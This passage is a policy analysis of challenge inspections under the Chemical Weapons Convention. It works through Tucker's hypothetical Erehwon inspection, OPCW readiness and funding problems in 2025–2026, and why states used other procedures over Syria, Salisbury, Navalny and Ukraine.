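Paragraph 21 of Part X explicitly makes the host's version of the perimeter final if the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches it. In Huang's talk, the inspectors' version prevails, which is incorrect. As a safeguard, the host must also give access within the perimeter that the requesting state drew. Erehwon therefore cannot take a suspect building out of the inspectors' task, although it can add a field and a railway siding.

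The treaty requires access "as soon as possible" and within 108 hours at most, made up of 36 hours to bring the team to the perimeter and 72 hours to negotiate where the perimeter runs. Erehwon settled the perimeter at hour 28, so it no longer needs time to negotiate, but it still keeps the inspectors outside until hour 108. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considered the full 108 hours an absolute right of the host, a controversial interpretation. An innocent government might need some of that time to find out who owns a site, obtain a usable map and put away unrelated secrets.

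### How much time remains inside

Even if the host uses every permitted delay, the inspectors still have the full 84 hours inside. Under the definitions in Part I of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the clock for a routine inspection starts when the team arrives at the site, but for a challenge inspection it starts only when the team gets access to the site. Briefings before and after the work do not count in either case.

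Erehwon can delay the inspection by stalling at the airport and the perimeter, but cannot shorten it. The inspectors enter at 5:00 a.m. on 7 July and may stay until 5:00 p.m. on 10 July, eight days after the advance team landed.

Delays inside the site count against the 84 hours. The clock runs day and night, including while the inspectors argue with an escort outside a laboratory or wait for a key. The inspectors can stay longer only if the host agrees.

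Tucker expected each inspector to spend a third of the day inspecting, a third writing reports and doing support work, and a third resting. Over 84 hours, that gives 28 hours of inspection per person, or 840 for a team of 30. Keeping two inspectors at one gate round the clock would take 168 of those hours, and covering two gates this way would take 336, or 40% of the total. This helps explain why a large site needs a large team.

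On the second day the inspectors discover that Erehwon has told all the workers to stay at home, leaving only the manager of the complex. Officials present this as a favour, because the team can seal every gate but one and spend more time on the buildings. They are partly right, since closing one guarded gate would free 168 inspector-hours. But the inspectors can no longer question the people who ran the plants, and some doors stay shut while officials look for the keys.

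The inspectors also have to ration their samples. In 2002 the Secretariat estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyse five to seven on site: two soil samples or surface wipes, two or three liquid samples, and one or two waste water samples. Setting up the laboratory takes four to six hours. To be reasonably sure of results before the deadline, the team should take its samples in the first 36 hours, leaving at least 48 hours before the inspection ends. Later samples may require an extension or an outside laboratory.

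### What the host may hide

Chamberlain may have secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as a new way of making a herbicide or a confidential government project. The rules on managed access let Erehwon protect them. The treaty lists several methods that a host may use:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put covers over displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and switch off devices that display data;
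- restrict sample analysis to whether Schedule chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings or rooms to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Erehwon must negotiate the use of these methods with the team. It must also allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and seizures. In the United States, for example, the government would need a separate criminal warrant for each private owner at a site who refused to admit the inspectors. Most other countries do not require a criminal warrant. A host may act to protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a violation.

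Whenever the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' suspicion by other means. Suppose a workshop contains a secret radar part under a cover, and the inspectors suspect it is a machine for filling shells with nerve agent. The host could lift one corner of the cover to show that no pipes, pumps or tanks are attached. It could also let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. The inspectors need enough information to rule out a shell-filling machine, but they do not need to learn how the radar works.

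The inspectors still have a difficult judgement to make, because a cover can hide equipment that violates the Convention as well as legitimate equipment. British trial inspections suggest that a host can offer some form of access to even the most sensitive building if it prepares the site carefully. Refusing all access is therefore grounds for suspicion, though not proof of a violation.

Logging off computers protects legitimate data but also hides production records. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so even a team with access to the hard disks could examine them only as far as its skills allowed.

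Restrictions on sample analysis can hide still more. At the time of the workshop, the OPCW required "blinding" software, which conceals part of an instrument's results to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of the software's five levels, the chemist learns only whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical. The screen does not show which one, how well the sample matches the reference data, or whether the machine is working properly.

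The software also ignored chemicals not on any Schedule, so it would have missed the nerve agent later used in Salisbury. A team that suspected a new agent would have had to send the sample to an outside laboratory. The workshop proposed dropping the blinding software and letting the host's officials watch the full analysis, so they could see what the inspectors were learning.

On the last day, the team asks to sample some drums that seem to contain chemical waste. Erehwon refuses and instead offers effluent from the waste-treatment plant, to be analysed with blinding software. The test finds no Schedule 1 chemicals or breakdown products. That result is weak evidence about the drums and doesn't resolve the suspicion, because nobody has shown that their contents ever reached the treatment plant, which also handles waste from other factories.

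### Choosing buildings at random

Random selective access is the easiest method of managed access to analyse with arithmetic. Suppose a military depot has 40 storage bunkers that look the same from outside. Two contain chemical shells, and the host lets the inspectors enter any ten they choose.

The inspectors leave 30 bunkers unopened. The chance that one of the guilty bunkers is among those 30 is 30/40. If it is, 29 unopened places remain among the other 39 bunkers, so the chance that the other guilty bunker also escapes is 29/39. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing both, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of success:

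chance of entering at least one guilty bunker = 1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = about 44%

Inspectors who enter only a quarter of the bunkers have nearly an even chance of finding the shells. The host keeps most of its depot private but still runs a considerable risk if it is cheating. The chance of discovery rises to 76% if the inspectors enter 20 bunkers and to 90% if they enter 27.

A good tip can improve the inspectors' chances more than extra visits would. If satellite pictures narrow the search to 12 bunkers, the inspectors can spend all ten visits on those and have about a 98% chance of entering at least one bunker that holds shells.

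The treaty's example of this method lets inspectors select buildings "of their choice", so they can act on such a tip. Erehwon uses a much weaker version at Chamberlain's research laboratory. The building has 15 rooms, and officials let the inspectors into five, picked at random by room number. If one room held the evidence, the inspectors would have a one-in-three chance of entering it.

The five rooms are dimly lit and empty except for fume hoods. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a central hallway and asks to see it. The officials refuse, saying its number was not selected.

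Several workshop participants thought this was the wrong use of random selection. It works best when the rooms or buildings look alike and have the same purpose, because inspectors then have no reason to prefer one to another. In a research laboratory, some rooms may well deserve more attention than others. These participants would have had the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open and then choose five rooms to examine closely.

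Erehwon's argument also has a legal weakness. Erehwon has a duty to show that any building or object to which the team has not had full access is innocent, and drawing lots does not cancel that duty for the ten rooms that were not drawn. The officials could have opened the door of the high-security area and let one inspector look in, but they refused any alternative and left the suspicion unresolved.

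### The requesting state's observer

The requesting state may send an observer to see whether the inspectors are thorough. The US observer is a chemist from the Department of Defense who knows how chemical weapons are made. He can recommend that the inspectors look at a particular building, but they do not have to follow his advice. He can also give the team leader confidential details that the United States left out of its letter.

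Erehwon may refuse to admit the requesting state's observer. Under the treaty, a host should as a rule accept the observer, and the final report must record any refusal. An admitted observer can go to the perimeter with the team, but sees only as much of the site as the host permits. He has the right to communicate with his country's embassy or, if there is none, with his government directly. The requesting state pays for his stay.

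The host has some reason to be wary of the observer, who works for a foreign government and does not share the inspectors' duty to protect confidential information. Erehwon puts him on the fifth floor of the airport hotel and the inspectors on the third, and bars them from visiting each other. In a British mock inspection, the hosts shut an inquisitive observer in a small room throughout, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information. The workshop concluded that a host should show the observer enough to let him confirm that the inspection was fair.

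### The report and the penalty for abuse

Back in The Hague, the team has 72 hours to produce a preliminary report for the Director-General, who passes it to the two states and the Council. Erehwon then receives a draft of the final report and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the Secretariat decides which changes to accept. The final report goes to all States Parties, and an appendix with the sensitive details stays locked up in The Hague.

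The report must cover what the team found and how much access and cooperation the host provided. This gives some force to the host's duty to answer suspicions. If Erehwon keeps the inspectors out of Chamberlain's high-security area, they cannot break in, but they can report the refusal to every member of the treaty.

The team has found no chemical weapons at Chamberlain. It has had some access to every structure, taken a few samples and detected no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, but it leaves with several unresolved questions. Workshop participants expected this kind of inconclusive result. A government with filled shells to hide would almost certainly keep the inspectors out of the building, because obstruction would do it less political damage than a proven violation.

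The Council must then consider whether Erehwon broke the treaty, whether the American request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the United States abused its right to ask. Both states may take part in this review. A finding of abuse would need a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes.

Erehwon's deputy foreign minister argues that the inspection was frivolous and abusive because it produced no credible evidence of a violation. He demands that the United States repay his government's expenses and lost profits and also pay punitive damages for the bad publicity.

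Under Article IX in the OPCW's text of the treaty, if the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should bear any of the financial costs of the inspection, but it does not have to impose them. The article does not mention punitive damages. A failure to find weapons does not make a request abusive, since an inspection is meant to clarify a concern. The United States could point to the drums and the high-security area that Erehwon kept closed and, if it were willing to disclose them, to the paediatrician's report, the telephone call and the infrared pictures. The scenario ends before the Council decides.

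## Keeping an unused inspection power ready

In the Erehwon scenario, the first inspectors landed 33 hours after the American letter reached The Hague. That is too little time to train a chemist or to count on a foreign ministry to issue 30 visas. The OPCW therefore needs a standing capacity, meaning inspectors, equipment, procedures and legal powers that it keeps ready.

At their First Review Conference in 2003, the States Parties asked the Technical Secretariat to "continue maintaining a high standard of readiness" for a challenge inspection and to report any problems to the Executive Council. They repeated the request in 2008, and in 2013 they asked for improvement. The Director-General responds with notes to the Council. The notes of July 2024 and July 2025 follow much the same outline, so comparing them shows what changed in a year.

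### What has to exist before a request arrives

Under Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, only specially designated inspectors can carry out challenge inspections. The Director-General selects them from the inspectors who do routine inspections. A team for a site like Chamberlain needs analytical chemists, chemical engineers and munitions specialists, and people to handle communications, logistics and safety. According to Tucker, the Secretariat has to find them all among its own staff and cannot hire outside experts.

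The pool of inspectors must be much larger than the team, because some inspectors will be abroad on routine work when the request arrives. The host may also have excluded inspectors from certain countries in advance, and the team needs a reasonable mix of nationalities for political reasons.

The equipment for Erehwon weighed six tonnes, took up 15 cubic metres, and included a mass spectrometer, X-ray gear, seals and breathing apparatus. Some items were difficult to fly, such as chemicals classed as dangerous goods, instruments containing radioactive isotopes, and medical kits with controlled drugs. The Secretariat may bring only equipment that meets specifications approved by the Conference, so it cannot buy a better detector at the last minute. It stores its equipment at its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, along with a laboratory that inspectors can set up in the field.

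The OPCW has no aircraft. The negotiators considered buying some but found the cost too high, and the Secretariat later rejected chartering planes from the UN's World Food Programme for the same reason. A charter flight also needs visas for its crew and diplomatic clearance from every country on the route. By 2002 the Secretariat had concluded that commercial flights were usually the quickest and cheapest option, even if a large team had to split up, as one did on the way to Erehwon.

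Deployed teams also need support at all hours. The Secretariat's Situation Centre provides it and passes the teams' information to senior managers in The Hague.

### The readiness note of July 2025

By July 2025 the Secretariat had created an Office of Special Missions to organise all its non-routine operations, including any challenge inspection. The office was to have a small core staff and draw on other divisions for the rest.

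Much of the OPCW note is a list of training courses. Eleven new inspectors completed their mandatory training, compared with six in the previous year's note. Sixteen people attended a workshop on the practical side of challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and 11 took an introductory course on the rules and procedures. Ten practised setting up the mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. Eighteen inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation that included role-play, which would be useful when negotiating the perimeter of an inspection site.

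The most realistic training took place in Slovakia in May 2025. Thirteen inspectors worked through complex scenarios with real chemical warfare agents present, and instructors assessed how they scouted the site, took samples and documented the chain of custody. Twelve inspectors had done similar training in Serbia in March 2024. In its July 2024 note, the OPCW acknowledged that it had held no exercises in the reporting period, so it apparently did not count the Serbia course or a laboratory drill for seven chemists as exercises. The 2025 note counts the Slovakia course as an exercise, but does not report on the table-top exercises that the Secretariat had planned for late 2024.

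The Secretariat cannot close the other gaps by itself. The Verification Annex obliges States Parties to make certain arrangements in advance, and many have not done so. The table shows how many of the 193 had made each arrangement.

| Arrangement | By 31 May 2024 | By 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visas valid for two years issued or promised, or no visa needed | 147 | 144 |
| Points of entry designated | 143 | 142 |
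| Permanent clearance number for non-scheduled aircraft | 22 | 51 |
| Radio frequencies for inspectors provided, or a way to get them quickly | 84 | 86 |

Flight clearance improved greatly, and another 43 states had either renewed a clearance number annually or explained how to get one quickly. The other figures barely changed. Even if the same states made every arrangement, no more than 51 could have had all four arrangements permanently in place by May 2025.

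Of these gaps, a visa delay matters more than the lack of an agreed radio frequency, which inspectors can probably get after they land. The host does not have to start recording vehicles until the team has arrived, so if the visas take three days, a host that already knows about the request has three more days to drive lorries out of the site unrecorded. The Secretariat suggests that states could waive their usual visa requirements for a challenge inspection.

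It also asks governments to agree in advance to supply aircraft at short notice, host exercises, and share research on protective equipment, antidotes and decontamination. Aircraft would be especially useful in or near a war zone, where commercial airlines may have stopped flying.

The Secretariat concludes in both notes that it maintained its readiness. This is its own assessment, and the evidence is mainly courses held and people trained. Neither note gives how long it would take to get a full team and its equipment onto a plane. The Secretariat could measure this with an unannounced drill, by calling the duty staff on a Sunday night, naming a country, and counting the hours until 30 qualified inspectors and six tonnes of equipment are ready to leave.

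### What trial inspections have taught

Governments have long rehearsed challenge inspections. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had run trials, some with OPCW staff.

Britain's trials took place at government sites and dealt largely with how a host could protect national security and intelligence secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented the lessons at Tucker's workshop. The most important lesson was that, with careful preparation, a host can give some access to any sensitive building.

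If a defence ministry tells its own government that it can never let foreigners into a certain laboratory, the British experience suggests that it can. But the evidence comes from hosts that had agreed to be inspected and presumably had no chemical weapons to hide, so it does not predict what a dishonest government would do.

Hosts also learned to find out answers they did not know instead of guessing, and not to be too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious if they felt they were being steered. Walker advised inspectors to corroborate whatever the host told them, follow paper trails, and avoid building the mission around their equipment. If an escort says that a tank holds solvent, for example, a delivery note may show whether this is true sooner than a mass spectrometer would.

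Each trial had about ten inspectors. Ten people can provide about 280 person-hours of inspection, fewer than the 336 needed to guard two gates round the clock. A trial of that size therefore cannot show how a team would watch the exits of a large chemical complex while searching its buildings. Participants in Tucker's workshop in Washington tried to think through that larger case, but only in discussion.

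A bigger exercise would solve the problem of scale but would still have a willing host. The host country wants the exercise to go well, and its officials can pretend to obstruct the inspectors without risking sanctions or their jobs. They may hide a few drums for the inspectors to find, but they have not spent years designing a factory to look innocent. In Slovakia the inspectors worked with real nerve agents or other warfare chemicals, which tested their protective suits and sampling well but taught them little about how a frightened plant manager would lie to them.

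Political pressure is just as hard to rehearse. Council members could practise voting within 12 hours, but nobody would learn how their governments would vote if the accused state were an important ally or gas supplier. The team leader in an exercise does not face television crews at the gate, as the team leader at Chamberlain did, or hostile press briefings from two governments.

Inspectors will therefore face some of the hardest parts of the job for the first time in a real inspection. Tucker warned that a badly run first inspection could damage the treaty's credibility and its power to deter.

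### One pool of inspectors

The same people carry out routine and challenge inspections, so routine work gives them constant practice for a challenge inspection. An inspector who has checked mass balances in 40 factories knows what a normal set of batch records looks like and is more likely to notice an abnormal one. A separate force kept only for challenge inspections would cost more and probably lose its skills.

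Inspectors learn other parts of the job on non-routine missions, where they have had to travel at short notice, interview witnesses and protect samples from tampering. Team leaders with experience of investigations taught the introductory course in 2024. But a government that has asked for help, as Ukraine and the United Kingdom did, has little reason to dispute a perimeter or deny access. Inspectors got more practice with an uncooperative host in Syria under Assad.

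The drawback of a shared pool is that cuts in routine work also give inspectors less practice for challenge inspections, which have never taken place. If the OPCW completes all 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, it will have carried out 1,128 between 2020 and 2026, a third fewer than at the pre-pandemic rate of 241 a year. Inspectors have lost the most practice in sampling, which was part of only 14 industry inspections across the whole inspectorate between 2020 and 2025.

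That inspector may now have to leave. OPCW staff rules generally limit inspectors to seven years, so the organisation has to replace about a seventh of them each year on average. The Secretariat says in its 2025 note that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of technical specialists and pass on what they know. Munitions experts are a likely example, since no declared stockpiles remain for training new ones.

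The States Parties have softened the tenure limit. In November 2022 the Conference allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, and it adopted another decision on rehiring in November 2024. In March 2025 the Executive Council extended the idea to other staff, allowing the Director-General, in exceptional cases, to open a post to rehiring for a further seven years. The Secretariat reports that the return of experienced inspectors has noticeably improved its work. A tenure limit does help bring in people with newer technical knowledge and from more countries, but it suits an inspectorate with regular work better than one that must stay ready for a kind of inspection it has never carried out.

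### When the money runs out

Routine and challenge inspections also compete for money. In 2002 the OPCW's budget had no separate line for challenge inspections. In the Erehwon scenario, a shortage of funds had left most of the 200 inspectors without routine work, so it was easy to find 30 for a challenge inspection, but paying for their trip meant cancelling still more routine inspections. The workshop discussed a contingency fund but concluded that cost should not decide whether a state asks for an inspection, since the treaty obliges members to provide the money.

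A fund or budget line is useful only if members pay their contributions, and in 2026 many payments did not arrive. Deutsch reported that by November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, put the unpaid contributions at about €20 million. Dallafior, the Director-General, told member states on 23 November that she had ordered every branch of the Secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while it assessed the situation and reviewed its plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, reported her warning that operations could stop from 1 January.

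In October, the arms control scholar Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the US government had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

A pause in operations does not suspend the treaty, so if a State Party requested a challenge inspection in December, all the usual deadlines would apply. As in the scenario, inspectors would be easy to find because their other trips would be called off. The Secretariat would have to pay for flights, freight and laboratory work while trying not to default on its existing bills. A rich requesting state could offer an aircraft, as Tucker mentions, but the host would probably question the independence of inspectors who arrived on its accuser's plane.

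A one-month pause should not help a government with a secret programme much. A hidden plant that exists in December will probably still be there in February, and its owners have to worry about an inspection for as long as it operates. A long shortage of money would be more dangerous, because experienced inspectors would leave and their successors would get less practice. The OPCW could restore its funds in a day if member states paid their arrears, but training new inspectors and giving them experience would take much longer.

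Dallafior gave her warning at a meeting that the OPCW broadcast on its website, so any government considering a violation could watch it. Such a government might conclude that inspectors would come late or not at all. It might also reason that the United States would find the money quickly if it had a serious suspicion. The warning is bad news for members that rely on the system for reassurance. They have paid for an inspectorate that may not be able to travel, and the country that owes it the most is the United States, whose officials defended challenge inspections as a deterrent in 2002.

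## Why states have accused each other without asking for a challenge inspection

The United States defended challenge inspections as a deterrent in 2002. By then it had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention but had never requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden recounts in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that in 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held "several thousand metric tons of weaponized and bulk agent". That would have been more than Syria later declared. Iran denied the charge.

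Tucker suspected that the US government did not want to reveal the intelligence behind its claim. The government may also have believed that a stockpile existed without knowing where to send inspectors. Inspectors at the right depot would have had a good chance of finding it, because a stock of thousands of tonnes needs bunkers and guards.

Cuba accused the United States of breaking the Convention at its military base at Guantánamo Bay. Cuba could legally have requested a challenge inspection there, because Article IX covers any place under a state's jurisdiction or control as well as its territory. Tucker does not say why Cuba didn't request one. Cuba had reason to hesitate, because the United States could have responded by requesting an inspection of any site in Cuba.

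A public accusation commits the accuser to very little. A government can repeat it for years, but an inspection produces a report that may contradict the accusation.

### The easier power that nobody used

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on the Ghouta area of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's count. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention.

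On 27 September the Executive Council turned the plan into a decision, which gave every State Party a new power to prompt inspections. If a government identified a site as part of the Syrian programme, the Secretariat had to inspect it "as soon as possible" unless the Director-General judged the inspection unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter.

Trapp notes that this went well beyond the normal challenge procedure, because the Council could not stop the inspection. An accuser did not have to consider how the Council would vote. Syria could not use the provision against an accuser, since it applied only to sites in Syria. Russia, Syria's most powerful ally, had helped to write the plan, and the UN Security Council backed it with a binding resolution that required Syria to give inspectors access.

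The provision also had weaknesses. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that the decision set no detailed procedure for these inspections and politicised the Director-General's role by giving him a veto. Inspectors would have arrived without agreed rules on perimeters, exits and deadlines. The Director-General would have had to take personal responsibility for either approving an American request over Russian objections or refusing it.

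Bertha found no record that anyone used the provision, and no document explaining why nobody had. She suggests three possibilities: no state named a site, the Director-General refused, or members considered the consultations with Syria still under way. Trapp states flatly that nobody invoked the mechanism. So it is likely that no state named a site. The talks with Syria dragged on for years and may have given governments an excuse to wait.

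The unused provision helps narrow down why states held back over Syria. Fear of losing a Council vote cannot explain it. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation than usual, although Syria could still have asked for an ordinary challenge inspection of its accuser. Governments may not have known exactly where to send inspectors, may not have wanted to reveal what they knew, or may have feared that inspectors would find nothing. They may also have wanted to keep Syria cooperating. This was probably a strong motive at first, because until June 2014 other states needed the Syrian government's help to ship its declared chemicals out of the country during the war.

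By then there were new reports of chemical attacks, as well as doubts about Syria's declaration. The Director-General consulted the main governments informally and set up two missions with Syria's consent, one to investigate attacks and one to examine the declaration. According to Trapp, states avoided the treaty's own procedures because nobody had used them before, governments seem to have feared excessive political risks, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedures.

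The attacks continued, and researchers cited by Greengarden documented at least 336 over the whole war, attributing about 98% of them to the Syrian government. In July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons (Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020). The evidence came from an OPCW investigation team that member states had created two years earlier, not from a challenge inspection.

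### Salisbury, Navalny and the war in Ukraine

In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of trying to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. It summoned the Russian ambassador, expelled 23 diplomats, opened a criminal investigation and invited OPCW experts to check its identification of the poison. Two designated laboratories confirmed that the victims had been exposed to a toxic chemical, and two others found it in samples from the area. Their results matched Britain's.

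A challenge inspection would have had to take place at a particular site in Russia. Arms Control Law pointed out at the time that Britain would need extraordinarily precise information about where someone had made or stored the agent. That information would be especially hard to get if a chemist had recently made a small batch, since a few grams may come from one laboratory bench, with no production line for inspectors to find.

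According to Trapp, Britain did not follow Article IX when it demanded an explanation from Russia. British officials also alluded to an undeclared part of the Russian programme, but never formally raised it at the OPCW as a violation. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for the death of Dawn Sturgess, who had handled a discarded perfume bottle containing Novichok.

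The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in August 2020. Doctors treated him in Berlin, and Germany asked the OPCW for technical help. OPCW laboratories confirmed an agent of the Novichok type. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned there with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. In March 2026 the UK government called on Russia to answer questions under paragraph 4 of Article IX, which lets a state seek an explanation through the Executive Council. By then inspectors would probably have found little in the prison, and a search for the source of the toxin would have faced the same difficulty as in the Salisbury case.

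Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reports that OPCW experts have made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine and verified that the tear gas CS was present on the battlefield. The Convention allows police to use CS but bans it as a method of warfare.

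On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked the Secretariat for further support with its own investigations, and Russia requested assistance over alleged chemical attacks in Ukraine. The Secretariat met the Russian delegation on 18 July and sent it written questions on 21 July about what the assistance might involve. Russia replied in September, in Russian only, and the Secretariat wrote back on 3 October.

By March 2026 the Secretariat had promised to provide experts for a Ukrainian-led effort to identify those responsible. In November, *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that Moscow expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027. Russia also planned to present material against Ukraine at that month's session. Any visit will depend on whether the OPCW can pay for it.

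A challenge inspection is poorly suited to Russia's and Ukraine's allegations that the other has used tear gas in battle. Finding a depot full of CS grenades in either country would prove little, because states may hold tear gas for their police. The violation is using it in battle, and each government can invite experts to investigate that on territory it controls without challenging the other.

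### What governments used instead

Some substitutes for a challenge inspection are only requests for the suspected state to explain itself, while others involve sending OPCW staff into the field. The table compares the main ones.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Whose consent it needs | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral clarification | Any State Party | None, but the suspected state writes the answer | Nothing formal; the asking state judges the answer |
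| Clarification through the Council | Any State Party | None, but the suspected state writes the answer | Experts may report on existing information; the Council may recommend measures |
| Fact-Finding Mission | Director-General, in 2014 | Syria's | Whether someone used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, but not who |
| Declaration Assessment Team | Director-General, in 2014 | Syria's | Whether Syria's declaration has gaps or contradictions |
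| Investigation and Identification Team | Secretariat, on the Conference's instructions of 2018 | None for its mandate; Syria's for visits | Who was responsible for attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or found likely |
| Technical assistance visit | The state that wants help | Only that state's | Which chemicals are present, but not who used them |

The formal deadlines for clarification are short. A suspected state has ten days to answer a direct request. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can go to the Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours, and the suspected state has another ten days to reply. The Council may then appoint experts, but they cannot carry out their own inspection.

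Under this procedure, a guilty government can simply deny the charge. Governments have exchanged letters under Article IX about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, and the Secretariat has shared the letters with all members. In March 2026 Britain was still pressing the Sudanese government to publish the findings of its own investigation.

The Syrian missions produced much more evidence. The Fact-Finding Mission interviewed witnesses and collected environmental and medical samples. The Declaration Assessment Team mostly met with Syrian officials about Syria's declaration, but sometimes visited former weapons sites and took samples. The Director-General created both under his general authority to uphold the Convention, and the Council endorsed them afterwards.

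Both missions depended on consent. The member states never negotiated terms of reference for either one, so the missions could do only what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Trapp argues that this exposed them to charges of bias and poor procedure. A challenge inspection also leads to arguments, but the negotiators settled many of them in the treaty, including the distance between the perimeter and the nearest building.

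Neither mission could name a culprit. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to do so. It held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and the Islamic State group responsible for a mustard gas attack on Umm Hawsh in 2016. Russia disputed the mechanism's methods and vetoed its renewal.

Britain then led a campaign to give the OPCW this task. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and the Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team. Because the mandate came from a vote, Syria could not veto it. The team can report that it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a government's forces carried out an attack, but the Council and the Conference decide how to respond. The decision also lets the Director-General provide expertise to any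 state that asks for help identifying those responsible for an attack on its territory.

The Secretariat cannot order a challenge inspection, but the Fact-Finding Mission shows that it can do a lot if the host agrees. If the host refuses, another government has to request a challenge inspection in its own name.

### Should inspectors have gone in before the missiles?

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at the Barzah research centre outside Damascus and two storage sites near Homs. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argues that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

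Greengarden's argument takes up a question from Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist at the environmental organisation Green Cross, who asked why the Americans did not send inspectors if they knew enough about these places to bomb them. They could have supplied the coordinates. Greengarden also counted twelve Council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, enough to prevent the Council from blocking a request.

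Barzah is his best example. In November 2016 the Executive Council had ordered two inspections a year there, with access to every building and room. The Secretariat told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and let the inspectors in on 25 February, but they did not inspect every area. After a second visit that November, the OPCW reported that its samples had shown no scheduled chemicals and that inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention.

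Five months later, 76 missiles hit the centre. Scientists who worked there said they had been developing medicines. The inspectors may have missed something, Syria may have moved it in the five weeks between the notice and the first visit, or the American intelligence may have been wrong. Greengarden thinks a challenge inspection could have helped settle the matter, because it would have brought an American observer, wider sampling and a record of vehicles leaving the site.

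In Tucker's scenario, inspectors enter the suspect factory just under six days after the request, so a request on 8 April could have got a team into Barzah by 14 April, the day of the strikes. But this assumes that Syria would have kept to the deadlines. The Fact-Finding Mission could not enter Douma until almost a week after it arrived, because of poor security and a hostile crowd.

Syria could have objected that a state must exhaust all consultations before it requests a challenge inspection, as China, Iran and Russia have argued. The European Union reads Article IX differently, and the wording supports its view. The article urges consultation "without prejudice to" the right to an inspection, and the negotiators changed an earlier draft from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort". Tucker's workshop agreed with the EU, but warned that many countries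 would regard a request without private talks as a "slap in the face".

Greengarden admits that Syria might have refused all access, and that an open refusal would have harmed the challenge procedure. Such a refusal would also have given the accusing governments a clear treaty violation to cite, besides the disputed evidence about Barzah.

A more serious difficulty is that the three governments wanted to punish a chemical attack and discourage the next one. The Pentagon called the strikes a "justified, legitimate and proportionate response" to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons. An inspection could have established facts at Barzah but could have done little about helicopters carrying chlorine. Greengarden replies that force had not worked either. In April 2017 the United States had fired 59 missiles at the Shayrat airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack, but aircraft were taking off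 again within hours, and the attack on Douma followed a year later.

Greengarden makes a strong case that inspectors should have gone back to Barzah. His case that an inspection could have replaced the strikes is weaker, because he does not show that an inspection report would have restrained the Syrian government. Critics such as the US senator Tim Kaine said the strikes were illegal, and an inspection would not have settled that question, because the Convention does not authorise other states to use force even when a violation is proven.

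### Testing the reasons for restraint

The need to protect intelligence sources is a better explanation for Iran than for Syria. Tucker's workshop expected anything shown to the Council to leak, so it recommended using public evidence, such as press reports, as far as possible. Greengarden believes this would have been easy in Syria, where victims posted thousands of videos of attacks. But inspectors need to know where the gas was stored, which a video of an attack doesn't show.

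In April 2018 the United States bombed the buildings it suspected, so a request to inspect them would have disclosed little more. But if the intelligence was wrong, inspectors might have reported that the Americans had suspected a medical laboratory. Such a mistake was much harder to establish after a missile strike.

Fear of retaliation is reasonable, although Greengarden plays it down. He suggests that several states make the request together, so that no single one attracts a counter-request, and expects the Council to reject a baseless Syrian request as frivolous. But Syria could have challenged any or all of them, and stopping its request would have taken 31 votes. Even in July 2020, after the OPCW had formally blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks, only 29 Council members voted for the decision against Syria. A retaliatory inspection would therefore have had a good chance of going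 ahead.

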